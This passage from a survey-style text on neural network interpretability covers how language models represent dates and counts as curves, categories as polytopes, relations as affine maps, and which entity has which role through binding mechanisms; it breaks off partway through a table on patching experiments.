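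In an OpenAI embedding model, the distance along the curve between two dates of the year closely followed the number of days between them (correlation 0.97). Years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced, and the scale log(2019 − year) fitted them much better than an even one (correlation 0.99). On that scale, 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as 1900 to 1910. GPT-2 came out in 2019, which is some reason to use that year in the formula, but Modell and colleagues adopted the formula after an even scale had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

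### How a dictionary tiles a curve

A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. Four latents, one in each direction along two axes, reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two active latents. The dictionary can also tile the circle, spreading many latents around it and activating only the nearest one for each point. With ten latents, the squared error is at most about 10% of a point's squared length, and with 20 it is at most about 2%. Sparsity favours tiling, and a larger dictionary divides the circle into shorter stretches. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this causes much of the splitting in larger dictionaries.

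In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. For most counts, two latents were active together, and their relative strengths gave the positions in between.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing each shape well took many more latents than a compact dictionary would use, which is a small, fixed group of about one latent per dimension of the shape. The latents also overlapped and partly duplicated one another. In the case of calendar years, some latents were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

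Reading such latents one by one shows only pieces of the shape, so researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity of direction, the criterion Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate latents for colours, days and temperature. A method based on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, separated them clearly, though the comparison covered only three latents per concept. When the researchers applied this method to a whole dictionary, they also found a shape they had not been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

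### Categories as polytopes

The members of a category such as "animal" have no natural order that would place them along a curve. Park and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), instead represent "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. They represent a category with several values as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors of its members. The polytope is usually a simplex: a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and a shape with one more dimension for each further member.

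A simplex can be reducible even though it needs many dimensions. If its corners are all equally far apart, the shape does not encode any order or closeness among the members. Engels and colleagues use a simplex with one active value at a time as an example of a reducible feature.

In Park and colleagues' account of hierarchy, the step from a broad category to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broad category's vector. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0, 1), then the step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". "Mammal" and "bird" both measure 1 along "animal", so changing one to the other leaves the broader category unchanged.

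But right angles alone are weak evidence of a hierarchy. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that training does not determine the ordinary measure of angles, and that unrelated concepts also tend to be nearly perpendicular. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical arrangement from how often words appear near each other. The directions of greatest variation separate broad branches, and directions with less variation separate finer ones. This arrangement does not require exact right angles between concepts.

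Single directions can also recover a hierarchy. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), one concept counts as a kind of another if it scores highly on the other's attributes, each measured along its own direction. For animals, the results matched the hierarchy in WordNet, a database of word meanings, with an F1 score of up to 77.1 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of real links found.)

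### Telling a useful shape from a convenient plot

Defenders of single directions can correctly reply that enough of them will describe any curve. For example, six directions contain the whole character-count curve, and ten latents approximate it. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, and argue that the curve can be simpler because a dictionary breaks it into many pieces with many interactions. The case for describing a concept as a shape therefore depends on whether the shape explains something about the network that the separate pieces don't make clear.

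*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds similar circles in word2vec, a simple method that learns word embeddings from how often words occur together. If how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, a circle follows mathematically. A circle in a plot is therefore not enough to show that a network calculates with it.

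The evidence would be stronger if positions between the known values also meant something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation of Monday slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle tracked continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

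They then had the model predict the hour in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's representation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a different direction, associated with early and late times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but not by position on the ring.

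Gupta and colleagues also moved representations around the ring at a constant speed. In an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. In a late layer, it changed more smoothly, so smooth steering there is poor evidence of a continuous concept. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved the representation from one of the two days towards the centre of the ring, so they did not fill the gaps between days.

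These results are evidence against a continuous ring but not against arithmetic on a circle, because adding whole days requires only the seven points. The evidence against rotation in Llama 3.1 8B comes from Feucht and colleagues' experiments. Separate states are also easy to find for weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

For the character count, the evidence includes the attention heads' weights as well as the plot. The weights line up the curve for character count with the curve for line width, at an offset. A single rotation describes what a head does at every line width. Describing the same operation with latents requires a separate connection for each pairing of a range of counts with a range of widths.

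## A relation as a single map

The same rotation compares a character count with a line width for every pair of values. Researchers have tried to describe relations between entities in the same way, with one operation for each relation. Neurons, directions, latents and shapes may represent entities or concepts, but representing a fact such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) also requires a way to get from the subject to the object. If one fixed operation turned every musician's vector into the vector of that musician's instrument, that operation would correspond to the whole relation.

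### Displacements

The simplest candidate adds a fixed vector r, called a displacement, so that a + r = b whenever the relation leads from a to b. For example, adding a displacement turns "king" into "queen". *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) recounts that word vectors from 2013 also had roughly constant displacements from countries to capitals and between verb tenses. In later tests, displacements captured inflections, such as plurals, better than derivations, such as "teacher" from "teach".

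Displacements make it easy to combine relations, because following two relations in turn means adding their vectors. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied networks that learn a position for each entity and a displacement for each relation. Suppose that relation z always leads to the same entity as relation x followed by relation y, and that a network has learned three facts about entities a, b and c:

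a + r_x = b, b + r_y = c, a + r_z = c

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives r_z = r_x + r_y. One such triangle is enough to establish this rule for every entity, including those that appear in no z-fact in the training data. Without a triangle, a network can fit all its training facts and still have an r_z that differs from r_x + r_y.

Rydel tested this by training networks on facts that did not determine the rule, then adding a single fact that closed a triangle. After 2,000 more passes through the data, the networks correctly answered between 77% and 100% of the withheld z-questions, depending on their depth. Copies that continued training without the extra fact answered 3% to 11%. In another experiment, networks learned two separate groups of entities with the same relations. At first, they answered on average at most one of 80 questions linking the two groups. Adding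 one fact that joined the groups eventually raised the average to between 78 and 80, because only the displacement between the groups had been missing.

These networks had no nonlinear steps, and Rydel built their artificial worlds so that displacements would fit. Many ordinary relations cannot be represented this way. If Colin's vector is a and his wife's is b, then a displacement r for "is married to" must satisfy both a + r = b and b + r = a. Adding the equations gives 2r = 0, so r is zero and the two spouses have the same vector. If the equations hold only approximately, r must still be short and the spouses' vectors close together.

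Relations that give several subjects the same object cause a similar problem. If two people, a and b, speak French, then a + r and b + r are the same vector, so a and b must also be equal. Adding relations also loses their order, since r_father + r_mother equals r_mother + r_father. A person's father's mother would then be the same as their mother's father.

### Matrices

A matrix avoids all three problems. It computes each number of the output as a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, so it can rotate, stretch or mix vectors, or discard part of them. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two numbers in a vector, so it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and back again, as a symmetric relation requires. A matrix that discards everything except language can send two different people to "French". Reversing the order in which two matrices are applied usually changes the result,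 which distinguishes the two grandparents.

In 2000, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, which learns a vector for each entity and a matrix W_r for each relation from a set of (subject, relation, object) triples. If s is the subject's vector, W_r s should be close to the object's vector. The relation is thus an operation on the subject, rather than a second input alongside it as in Hinton's earlier family-tree network.

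A matrix still gives one output vector per subject, which is awkward when a relation has several right answers, such as Colin's two aunts. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) measured how well linear maps fit different kinds of relation between words. The fit was nearly perfect for inflections and derivations, but much worse for relations between word meanings and for facts about the world, especially where a subject can have several objects.

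Adding a fixed displacement b to the matrix's output Ws gives an affine map, Ws + b. Both earlier proposals are special cases. The map is Paccanaro and Hinton's when b is zero, and a displacement when W is the identity matrix.

### Extracting a map from a language model

Paccanaro and Hinton designed a system to store relations as matrices. Language models don't have this design, but in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether affine maps approximate how they get from a subject to an object. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and let F(s) be the vector in the last layer from which the model predicts the object. F includes everything the later layers do and is highly nonlinear. The method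 replaces F with an affine map based on F's slope.

1. Choose eight facts with the same relation. For each one, give the model a prompt that ends just before the object, with the other seven facts as solved examples.
2. Record the subject's vector s_i and the result F(s_i).
3. Compute the derivative J_i, a table of 4,096 × 4,096 slopes. Each slope shows how fast one number in F(s_i) changes as one number in s_i changes.
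4. Average over the eight facts: W = mean(J_i) and b = mean(F(s_i) − J_i s_i).
5. For a new subject, compute βWs + b and let the model's final step turn the result into a prediction.

The factor β compensates for slopes that are too shallow. In four relations, the model's output changed between subjects by 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as the average slopes predicted. For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues set β to 2.25.

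Unlike a probe, the map is not trained to give right answers. The researchers then measured its faithfulness, which they defined as the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top prediction. They used only facts the model got right and compared only the first token of the object.

They tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, ranging from people's occupations to the colours of fruit. They found robust maps for 48% of the relations, each agreeing with the model for more than half of the subjects. The average faithfulness in GPT-J was 0.59, or 0.43 without the scaling factor. The map for capital cities scored about 0.84 and the map for occupations about 0.44. Displacements alone did worse in every category of relation. Maps applied to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had processed it, also did poorly, so the method depends on information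 that those layers add.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of why a map could work once this information is present. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues prove that a small transformer can store facts by making each subject's vector a sum of the vectors for its attributes. For Miles Davis, one part of the vector would encode "trumpet" and another his birthplace. A later block then only needs to select the part relevant to the question, and for any one relation a matrix can do this. In their experiments, small transformers trained on random facts learned this arrangement. The selecting block also worked on entirely new facts without retraining, once the researchers had given the subjects suitable vectors.

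### Editing the subject through the map

Agreement with the model does not show that the model uses the same information as the map. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose that o is the output vector for Miles Davis and o′ the one for Cat Stevens, whose instrument is the guitar. If the map is a good approximation, then adding

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to Miles Davis's vector should make the model name the guitar.

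An exact inverse works badly in practice. If a matrix doubles one number and multiplies another by 0.01, raising both outputs by 0.1 requires raising the first input by 0.05 and the second by 10. If the desired change in the second output is mostly noise, the edit is dominated by a large, meaningless change. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which W has little effect.

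These edits changed the model's top prediction to the intended object in 81% of cases, averaged over relations. After one edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band." The edits did about as well as replacing the subject's whole vector with the other subject's.

The edits succeeded more often than the maps predicted the model's answers, because the model still runs its own nonlinear layers after an edit. A successful edit shows that W identifies the relevant part of the subject's vector, but not that the rest of the model's computation is linear.

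Maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then started the same sentence again. The model gave the true answer in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's map gave the true answer in 54% when applied to the last mention of the subject.

A relation's map can also be used to find concept directions like those in earlier sections. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) does this by inverting the map. For example, applying the inverse of the "is in the country" map to "France" gives a direction that can serve as a probe for French cities.

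### Which relations have a map

The method failed for some relations. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness at any layer, although GPT-J gave the right answer for many companies. The method tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

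Morphology, the formation of words from other words, is at the opposite extreme. Xia and Kalita applied the method to sets of 50 word pairs in GPT-J, and also tried the matrix W without the constant b. On 14 morphological relations, the matrix alone agreed with the model 90% of the time and the full affine map 95%. On other relations, the figures were 40% and 61%. Displacements could not reproduce morphology, but they did better than matrices on some other relations. In a multilingual test of Llama-7b on the typical colours of things, a displacement scored 45%, the matrix alone 19% and the affine map 70%.

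Xia and Kalita report that, on morphology, the matrix often produced the full form and consistently preferred it to the bare stem, which suggests it did more than copy the input. The scores alone can't show this, because they count only the first token, and "strongest" can begin with the same token as "strong". Xia and Kalita also took the best result from several layers for each relation, which raises all the scores somewhat.

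*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) argues that how well a linear map reproduces a model's answers for a relation depends largely on the subjects rather than on the relation itself. In OLMo-3-7B, another open model, maps agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. To predict such scores, the researchers averaged derivatives over prompts of the form "France is known for", which don't mention any particular relation. They applied the average to each subject and checked how highly the result ranked the answer the model would give when asked about the relation.

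Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the maps' faithfulness. On this account, a map works well if the answer is among the things the model already associates with the subject. For example, the model readily associates France with Paris but does not associate a minor actor with his father. The correlation was weaker in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69, and in three of the seven models a simpler reading of the subject's vector predicted faithfulness at least slightly better.

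The number of possible answers matters too. Maps for the gender of a first name did better than the ranking predicted, since there are only two possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives did worse, since nearly every subject has a different answer. The ranking predicted little about individual facts, with a median correlation of 0.24 within a relation.

Some of these measurements reflect flaws in the test. In the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map could match it without identifying any particular university. Some subjects' names also have unrelated associations. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for handling whistleblowing.

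The prompt's wording may matter as well. Hernandez and colleagues saw little change when they reworded the prompts for four relations. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different test, partly because they consider averaged derivatives a crude approximation. They found that linearity varies between models and layers, and that the effect of rewording on it also varies.

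### What the matrix and the constant contribute

An affine map adds a constant, which is the same for every subject, to a matrix term, which depends on the subject. Rohweder and colleagues also combined the constant from one relation's map with the matrix term from another's. They ran one test on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and another on 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right.

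| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix term | Other relation's matrix term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The capital map still produced 12 capitals when it used the matrix term for largest cities. The constant seems to determine which relation the map computes, while the matrix term supplies information about the subject that several relations can use. The test covered only two pairs of closely related relations. The finding also does not carry over to morphology, where Xia and Kalita's matrices worked well without any constant.

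### Compressing 47 maps into one model

If maps for different relations share most of their content, storing them together should take much less space. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same 47 relations in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the 47 matrices have about 788 million entries in total.

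Their smaller models build every relation's matrix from shared parts. In the simplest design, the matrix for relation r is

W_r = P_out (r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + … + r_k C_k) P_in

P_in reduces the subject's vector to a short list of numbers, and P_out expands the result back to full length. All relations share the small matrices C₁ to C_k. Only the weights r₁ to r_k differ between relations, and another shared matrix computes them from the language model's vector for the relation. With lists of 100 numbers and k = 8, P_in and P_out together have 819,200 parameters, the small matrices have 80,000 and the matrix that computes the weights has 32,768, for a total of about 932,000.

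Christ and colleagues trained such models to give the right objects without changing GPT-J. Even models with fewer than a million parameters decoded the facts considerably better than the 47 separate maps, whose average score was 0.41.

This comparison favours the shared model. It learned from the right answers and was scored on the same facts, while the separate maps came from eight examples each and had no such training. The formula that Christ and colleagues give for the separate maps also omits the scaling factor β, which made a large difference in the 2023 experiments.

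Third, the two studies define "faithfulness" differently. Hernandez and colleagues count how often a map agrees with the language model, and Christ and colleagues count how often it gives the correct answer. If GPT-J gives the wrong city for a company's headquarters, a map that reproduces the mistake is faithful only under the first definition. The 2023 study left out facts that the model got wrong, so the two measures agree there. Otherwise, a map trained on correct answers could score higher on the second measure than one that reproduces the model's answers perfectly, so a high score on that measure is weaker evidence about what the model does.

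A better comparison is with separate compressed matrices that Christ and colleagues trained in the same way as the shared model. The shared model outperformed these too, which suggests that the relations share structure.

The shared model had modest results on new facts. On an extended set of 79 relations, it got 42% of withheld facts right, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common object. It could construct maps for relations it had never trained on, but only if they were close in meaning to relations it had. The exception was arithmetic, where the model scored 96% on withheld relations after training on others such as "plus 6" and "minus 3".

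### Maps that extract properties

Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation to find out what the relations share. A map that encoded one specific relation should fail on the others. Many did, but some pairs scored above 0.7. In the extended set, the successful pairs formed blocks. Maps from a landmark, a city or a dish to its country could often replace one another, as could maps for different kinds of antonym. The same blocks appeared in two other language models.

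Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties. On this view, the map for "is a landmark in" returns whichever country the subject's vector is associated with, and would do the same if the subject were a city, so it encodes nothing specific to landmarks.

The maps for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and personality traits scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects. But these relations have only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. The country maps are more convincing because their relations have many possible answers. Other blocks come from the form of the words. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

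The researchers' expectations about properties were also sometimes wrong. They had grouped several relations under "age", including the young of animals and the ages associated with occupations, but none of these relations' maps worked for the others. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for roles and one for names. So two relations that people describe with the same word may not have interchangeable maps.

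The idea that these maps extract properties fits Rohweder and colleagues' finding that a neutral prompt predicts which maps work. It also explains why a successful map is weak evidence that a network has a part for the relation itself. A map that only extracts "France" does not distinguish being born in France from being a French landmark or a French dish, though these are different relations.

### Neurons for relations

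A network could also mark the relation separately from the subject. For example, it could have neurons that respond whenever a prompt asks about chief executives. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched for such neurons in two Llama-2 models in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). They used 12 relations from Hernandez and colleagues, with prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?"

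For each relation, they ranked the neurons by how well their outputs separated prompts about that relation from prompts about other ones, and kept the top 3,000. In the smaller model, this is about 0.4% of the 835,584 neurons they counted. Their count is broader than the one used so far because it includes the mixed values that a block adds to the residual stream.

They then set the 3,000 neurons to zero and asked 50 new questions about the same relation, using none of the subjects from the search. Accuracy fell for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the subjects were new, the neurons cannot just be storing individual facts. Removing them usually lowered accuracy in five other languages too, so the English wording that questions about one relation tend to share cannot fully explain the effect.

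Three thousand neurons is a large group, and relations differ in how many neurons they depend on. Removing only 50 reduced accuracy on questions about which constellation a star is in from 80% to 50%. On questions about people's occupations, the smaller model was still right about 20% of the time with 50,000 neurons removed.

The neurons also work together. Liu and colleagues found 103 questions that the smaller model still answered correctly after they removed the top 1,000 neurons, but got wrong after they removed the top 3,000. When they removed only the 2,000 additional neurons, the model failed on 25 of these questions, so most of the failures required removing both groups.

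Relations share many of these neurons. The lists for "father" and "mother" have 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, though the questions about both relations also concern many of the same people. Occupation and sporting position share 297 neurons with no such overlap in people. Removing one relation's neurons could also reduce accuracy on another. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport reduced accuracy on the athlete's position. Removing those for position had a weaker effect on sport, perhaps because the model has to identify the sport before it can name a position.

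Removing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In both models, accuracy on company headquarters rose slightly when the researchers removed the neurons for chief executives. Few of these effects were consistent between the two models, although both come from the same family and had the same training data. A list of neurons for one model is therefore of little use for predicting which relations depend on each other in another model.

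Liu and colleagues suspected that relations share neurons because they involve the same concepts, so they ran the same search for concepts such as "company" and "landmark". In the larger model, the neurons for chief executives overlapped noticeably with those for "company", and the neurons for a landmark's continent with those for "landmark". Most neurons were listed only for relations or only for concepts. The overlap depends on the cut-off of 3,000 neurons, which they chose because removing more began to damage unrelated relations.

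## Keeping track of which entity has which role

Relations such as "is the mother of" can also hold between people who appear only in the input text, so the network's weights store no facts about them. Given "Alice has daughter Beth", the network has to record in its activations that Alice is the mother and Beth the daughter. Recording which of several entities has which role or attribute is called binding.

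A list of active concepts does not show which entity has which role. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, the result is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Adding a third vector for "perched on" does not help, because a sum does not depend on the order of its parts.

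Attributes cause the same problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a hypothetical network with separate features for colours and shapes. If "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" are all active, the scene could contain a red apple and a green pear, or a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. It arises even if every concept has its own neuron, so it has little to do with superposition in the sense of features sharing directions.

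### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing directed relations like these. They based their argument on systematicity, by which they meant that anyone who can understand that the duck is on the capybara can also understand the reverse. A symbolic system has this property automatically, because on(duck, capybara) and on(capybara, duck) contain the same symbols in different places. A network that only adds up concepts has no such places. It could give every whole situation its own unit, but 1,000 animals would then need 999,000 units for "on" alone, and the network would learn nothing about a situation from learning about its reverse.

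The simplest solution is to give each object its own group of neurons, called a slot, and to use the same code in every slot so that the network can compare objects. Another is to use timing, so that the neurons for "red" and "apple" fire together at one moment and those for "green" and "pear" at another. Greff and colleagues point out that timing codes can become ambiguous when two objects share a feature, such as being red, and that these networks are incompatible with the usual training methods.

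### Tensor products and circular convolution

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a more general solution, the tensor product. It gives each role a vector too, and binds an entity to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose the duck is (1, 2), the capybara is (3, 1), "on top" is (0.6, 0.8) and "underneath" is (0.8, −0.6).

1. Binding the duck to "on top" gives a table with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6).
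2. Binding the capybara to "underneath" gives the rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6).
3. Adding the two tables gives (3, −1) and (2, 1), which represents the whole scene. The reverse scene would give (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).
4. To find out which animal is on top, take the overlap of each row with the "on top" vector. The results are 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is the duck.

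The answer is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If they only point in different directions, a suitably adjusted reading vector still works. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every role gets its own column of the table, and the tensor product becomes a set of slots.

The drawback is that the representations get large. Binding an entity represented by 1,000 numbers to a role represented by 100 produces 100,000 numbers. If the whole scene then fills a role in a larger scene, as in "Carol saw the duck on the capybara", the total rises to 10 million.

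Circular convolution, which Tony Plate proposed for this purpose in the 1990s, keeps the result at 1,000 numbers. The role vector r must be as long as the entity vector x, and the k-th number of the result is

z_k = Σ_j x_j r_(k−j),

where the positions wrap round from the end of the list to the beginning. This adds up the million products of the two vectors in 1,000 groups. Two animals together have 2,000 numbers, so a sum of two bound pairs cannot preserve both exactly. The usual way to retrieve an entity is to convolve the sum with a reversed copy of the role vector, which gives the entity plus noise. With random vectors and two stored pairs, the noise is about 1.4 times as long as the entity's own vector, so the result has a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the right entity. Its similarity to any unrelated entity is typically about 0.03, so a network with a list of known entities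 can still pick the right one. The noise grows as the network stores more pairs.

Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a third option, which assigns a fixed matrix to each role and represents the scene as

r = Ax + By,

with the animal on top as x and the one underneath as y. This also keeps the original length. If A and B are random rotations, the duck has one direction when it is on top and a nearly perpendicular one when it is underneath. The same space now has to hold twice as many directions, which increases the interference between them.

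All three codes still fail if the same relation holds between two pairs and each role has only one vector or matrix. Suppose the duck is on the capybara and a rabbit is on a turtle. The sum contains two animals on top and two underneath, and it would be the same if the duck were on the turtle and the rabbit on the capybara. A network therefore also has to mark which animals are paired.

### Binding vectors

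Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such marks in trained language models. They gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag to both members of a pair, so that the vector for a country in pair k is

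(vector for the country) + (tag for pair k).

Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag.

To test this, they averaged the vectors of the first and second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the first average from the second. Differences between particular countries average out, so the result estimates how the two tags differ. They added this difference to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's, which should swap the tags and move Alice to Bangkok. A similar calculation swaps the tags of the two names. The table gives the share of answers that agree with the original text.

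| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Tags of the countries swapped | 0% | 3% |
| Tags of the names swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because two large changes to the activations cancelled out, as they should if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

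The tags are not token positions, because exchanging the position signals of the two names barely changed the answers. They also do not form a fixed list. In a 13-billion-parameter model, mixtures of tags also worked as tags if the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%.

Tags from one kind of text partly work in another. Feng and Steinhardt took texts with three pairs, where chance is 33%, and replaced the tags with ones from texts about coloured shapes. The model then answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with 47% when the tags came from short biographies. The swaps worked better in larger models. Models often use these tags, but in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

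### Retrieving a partner from a long list

With two or three pairs, a tag could simply record whether a pair came first, second or third. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether recording the order is enough in longer lists. They compared three ways a model could find the answer to "What does Tim love?"

- The positional mechanism finds Tim's group by its place in the list, such as "fourth", and returns the item there. Here, position means the order of the groups, not the number of a token.
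- The lexical mechanism looks for the item bound to the name Tim.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", which the model has picked up earlier.

A pointer to the answer is useful because a transformer's attention only passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the "Tim" token therefore cannot receive information about tea, so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a "Tim" token that carries the information "loves tea". Instead, the "tea" token stores a pointer to Tim, which attention passes on to the question.

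The three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of prompts that make their answers differ. In one example, the first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers then copied the activation vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer.

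| If the copied vector carries | The model answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Tea |
| "The second group" | Jam |
| "Whatever goes with Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of them. Many of the answers that fit none of the mechanisms named an entity near the indicated position, as if the position were encoded only roughly. As the list grew from 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism's influence in the middle declined and the other two mechanisms contributed more. The reflexive mechanism's contribution grew mainly when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism's mainly when it came last. The results were similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion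 parameters.

Copying a pointer to "pie" would have the same effect as copying the answer "pie" itself. To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the copied vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the first prompt. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

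They then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives group i the score

Y_i = (broad peak around the positional group) + (spike at the lexical group) + (spike at the reflexive group).

The positional peak is a bell curve whose width depends on the peak's place in the list. The fitted formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95 on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. A positional mechanism that always picks exactly one group scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

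This comparison understates the positional mechanism, because a single guess that is close but wrong scores nothing. With the broad peak and no other mechanism, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the answer's position in its group. Order therefore contributes a good deal, but imprecisely.

The mixture also changes with the length of the text. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened. The positional mechanism became slightly stronger but even less precise, and in the first half of the text it could hardly distinguish any group except the first. They suggest this may be a reason language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

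### Transplanting a person into another family

Looking up a partner requires only a link between two entities. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) examines how models represent several linked relations. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how things are related, which lets an animal plan a route it has never taken. A comparable task for a language model is to work out from "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." that Alice is Carol's grandmother.

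The researchers tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each text stated two relations among three entities in one of 14 settings, including family trees, comparisons of age or height, company hierarchies, networks of genes that activate or suppress one another, and equal variables. In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters reliably answered questions about relations the text only implied. They still did so when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so their answers did not depend on prior associations with the names.

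To find out how the models did this, the researchers used a form of patching. They replaced the vectors at some tokens, in every layer, with vectors from another text. They call the result a mosaic, and they held it fixed while the model answered a question. They repeated each experiment 50 times with new names.

In the first experiment, the other text was about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the vectors at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. Four hypotheses about the code make different predictions.

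| What the model stores | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| A tag on each daughter naming her mother | Daisy | Undetermined |
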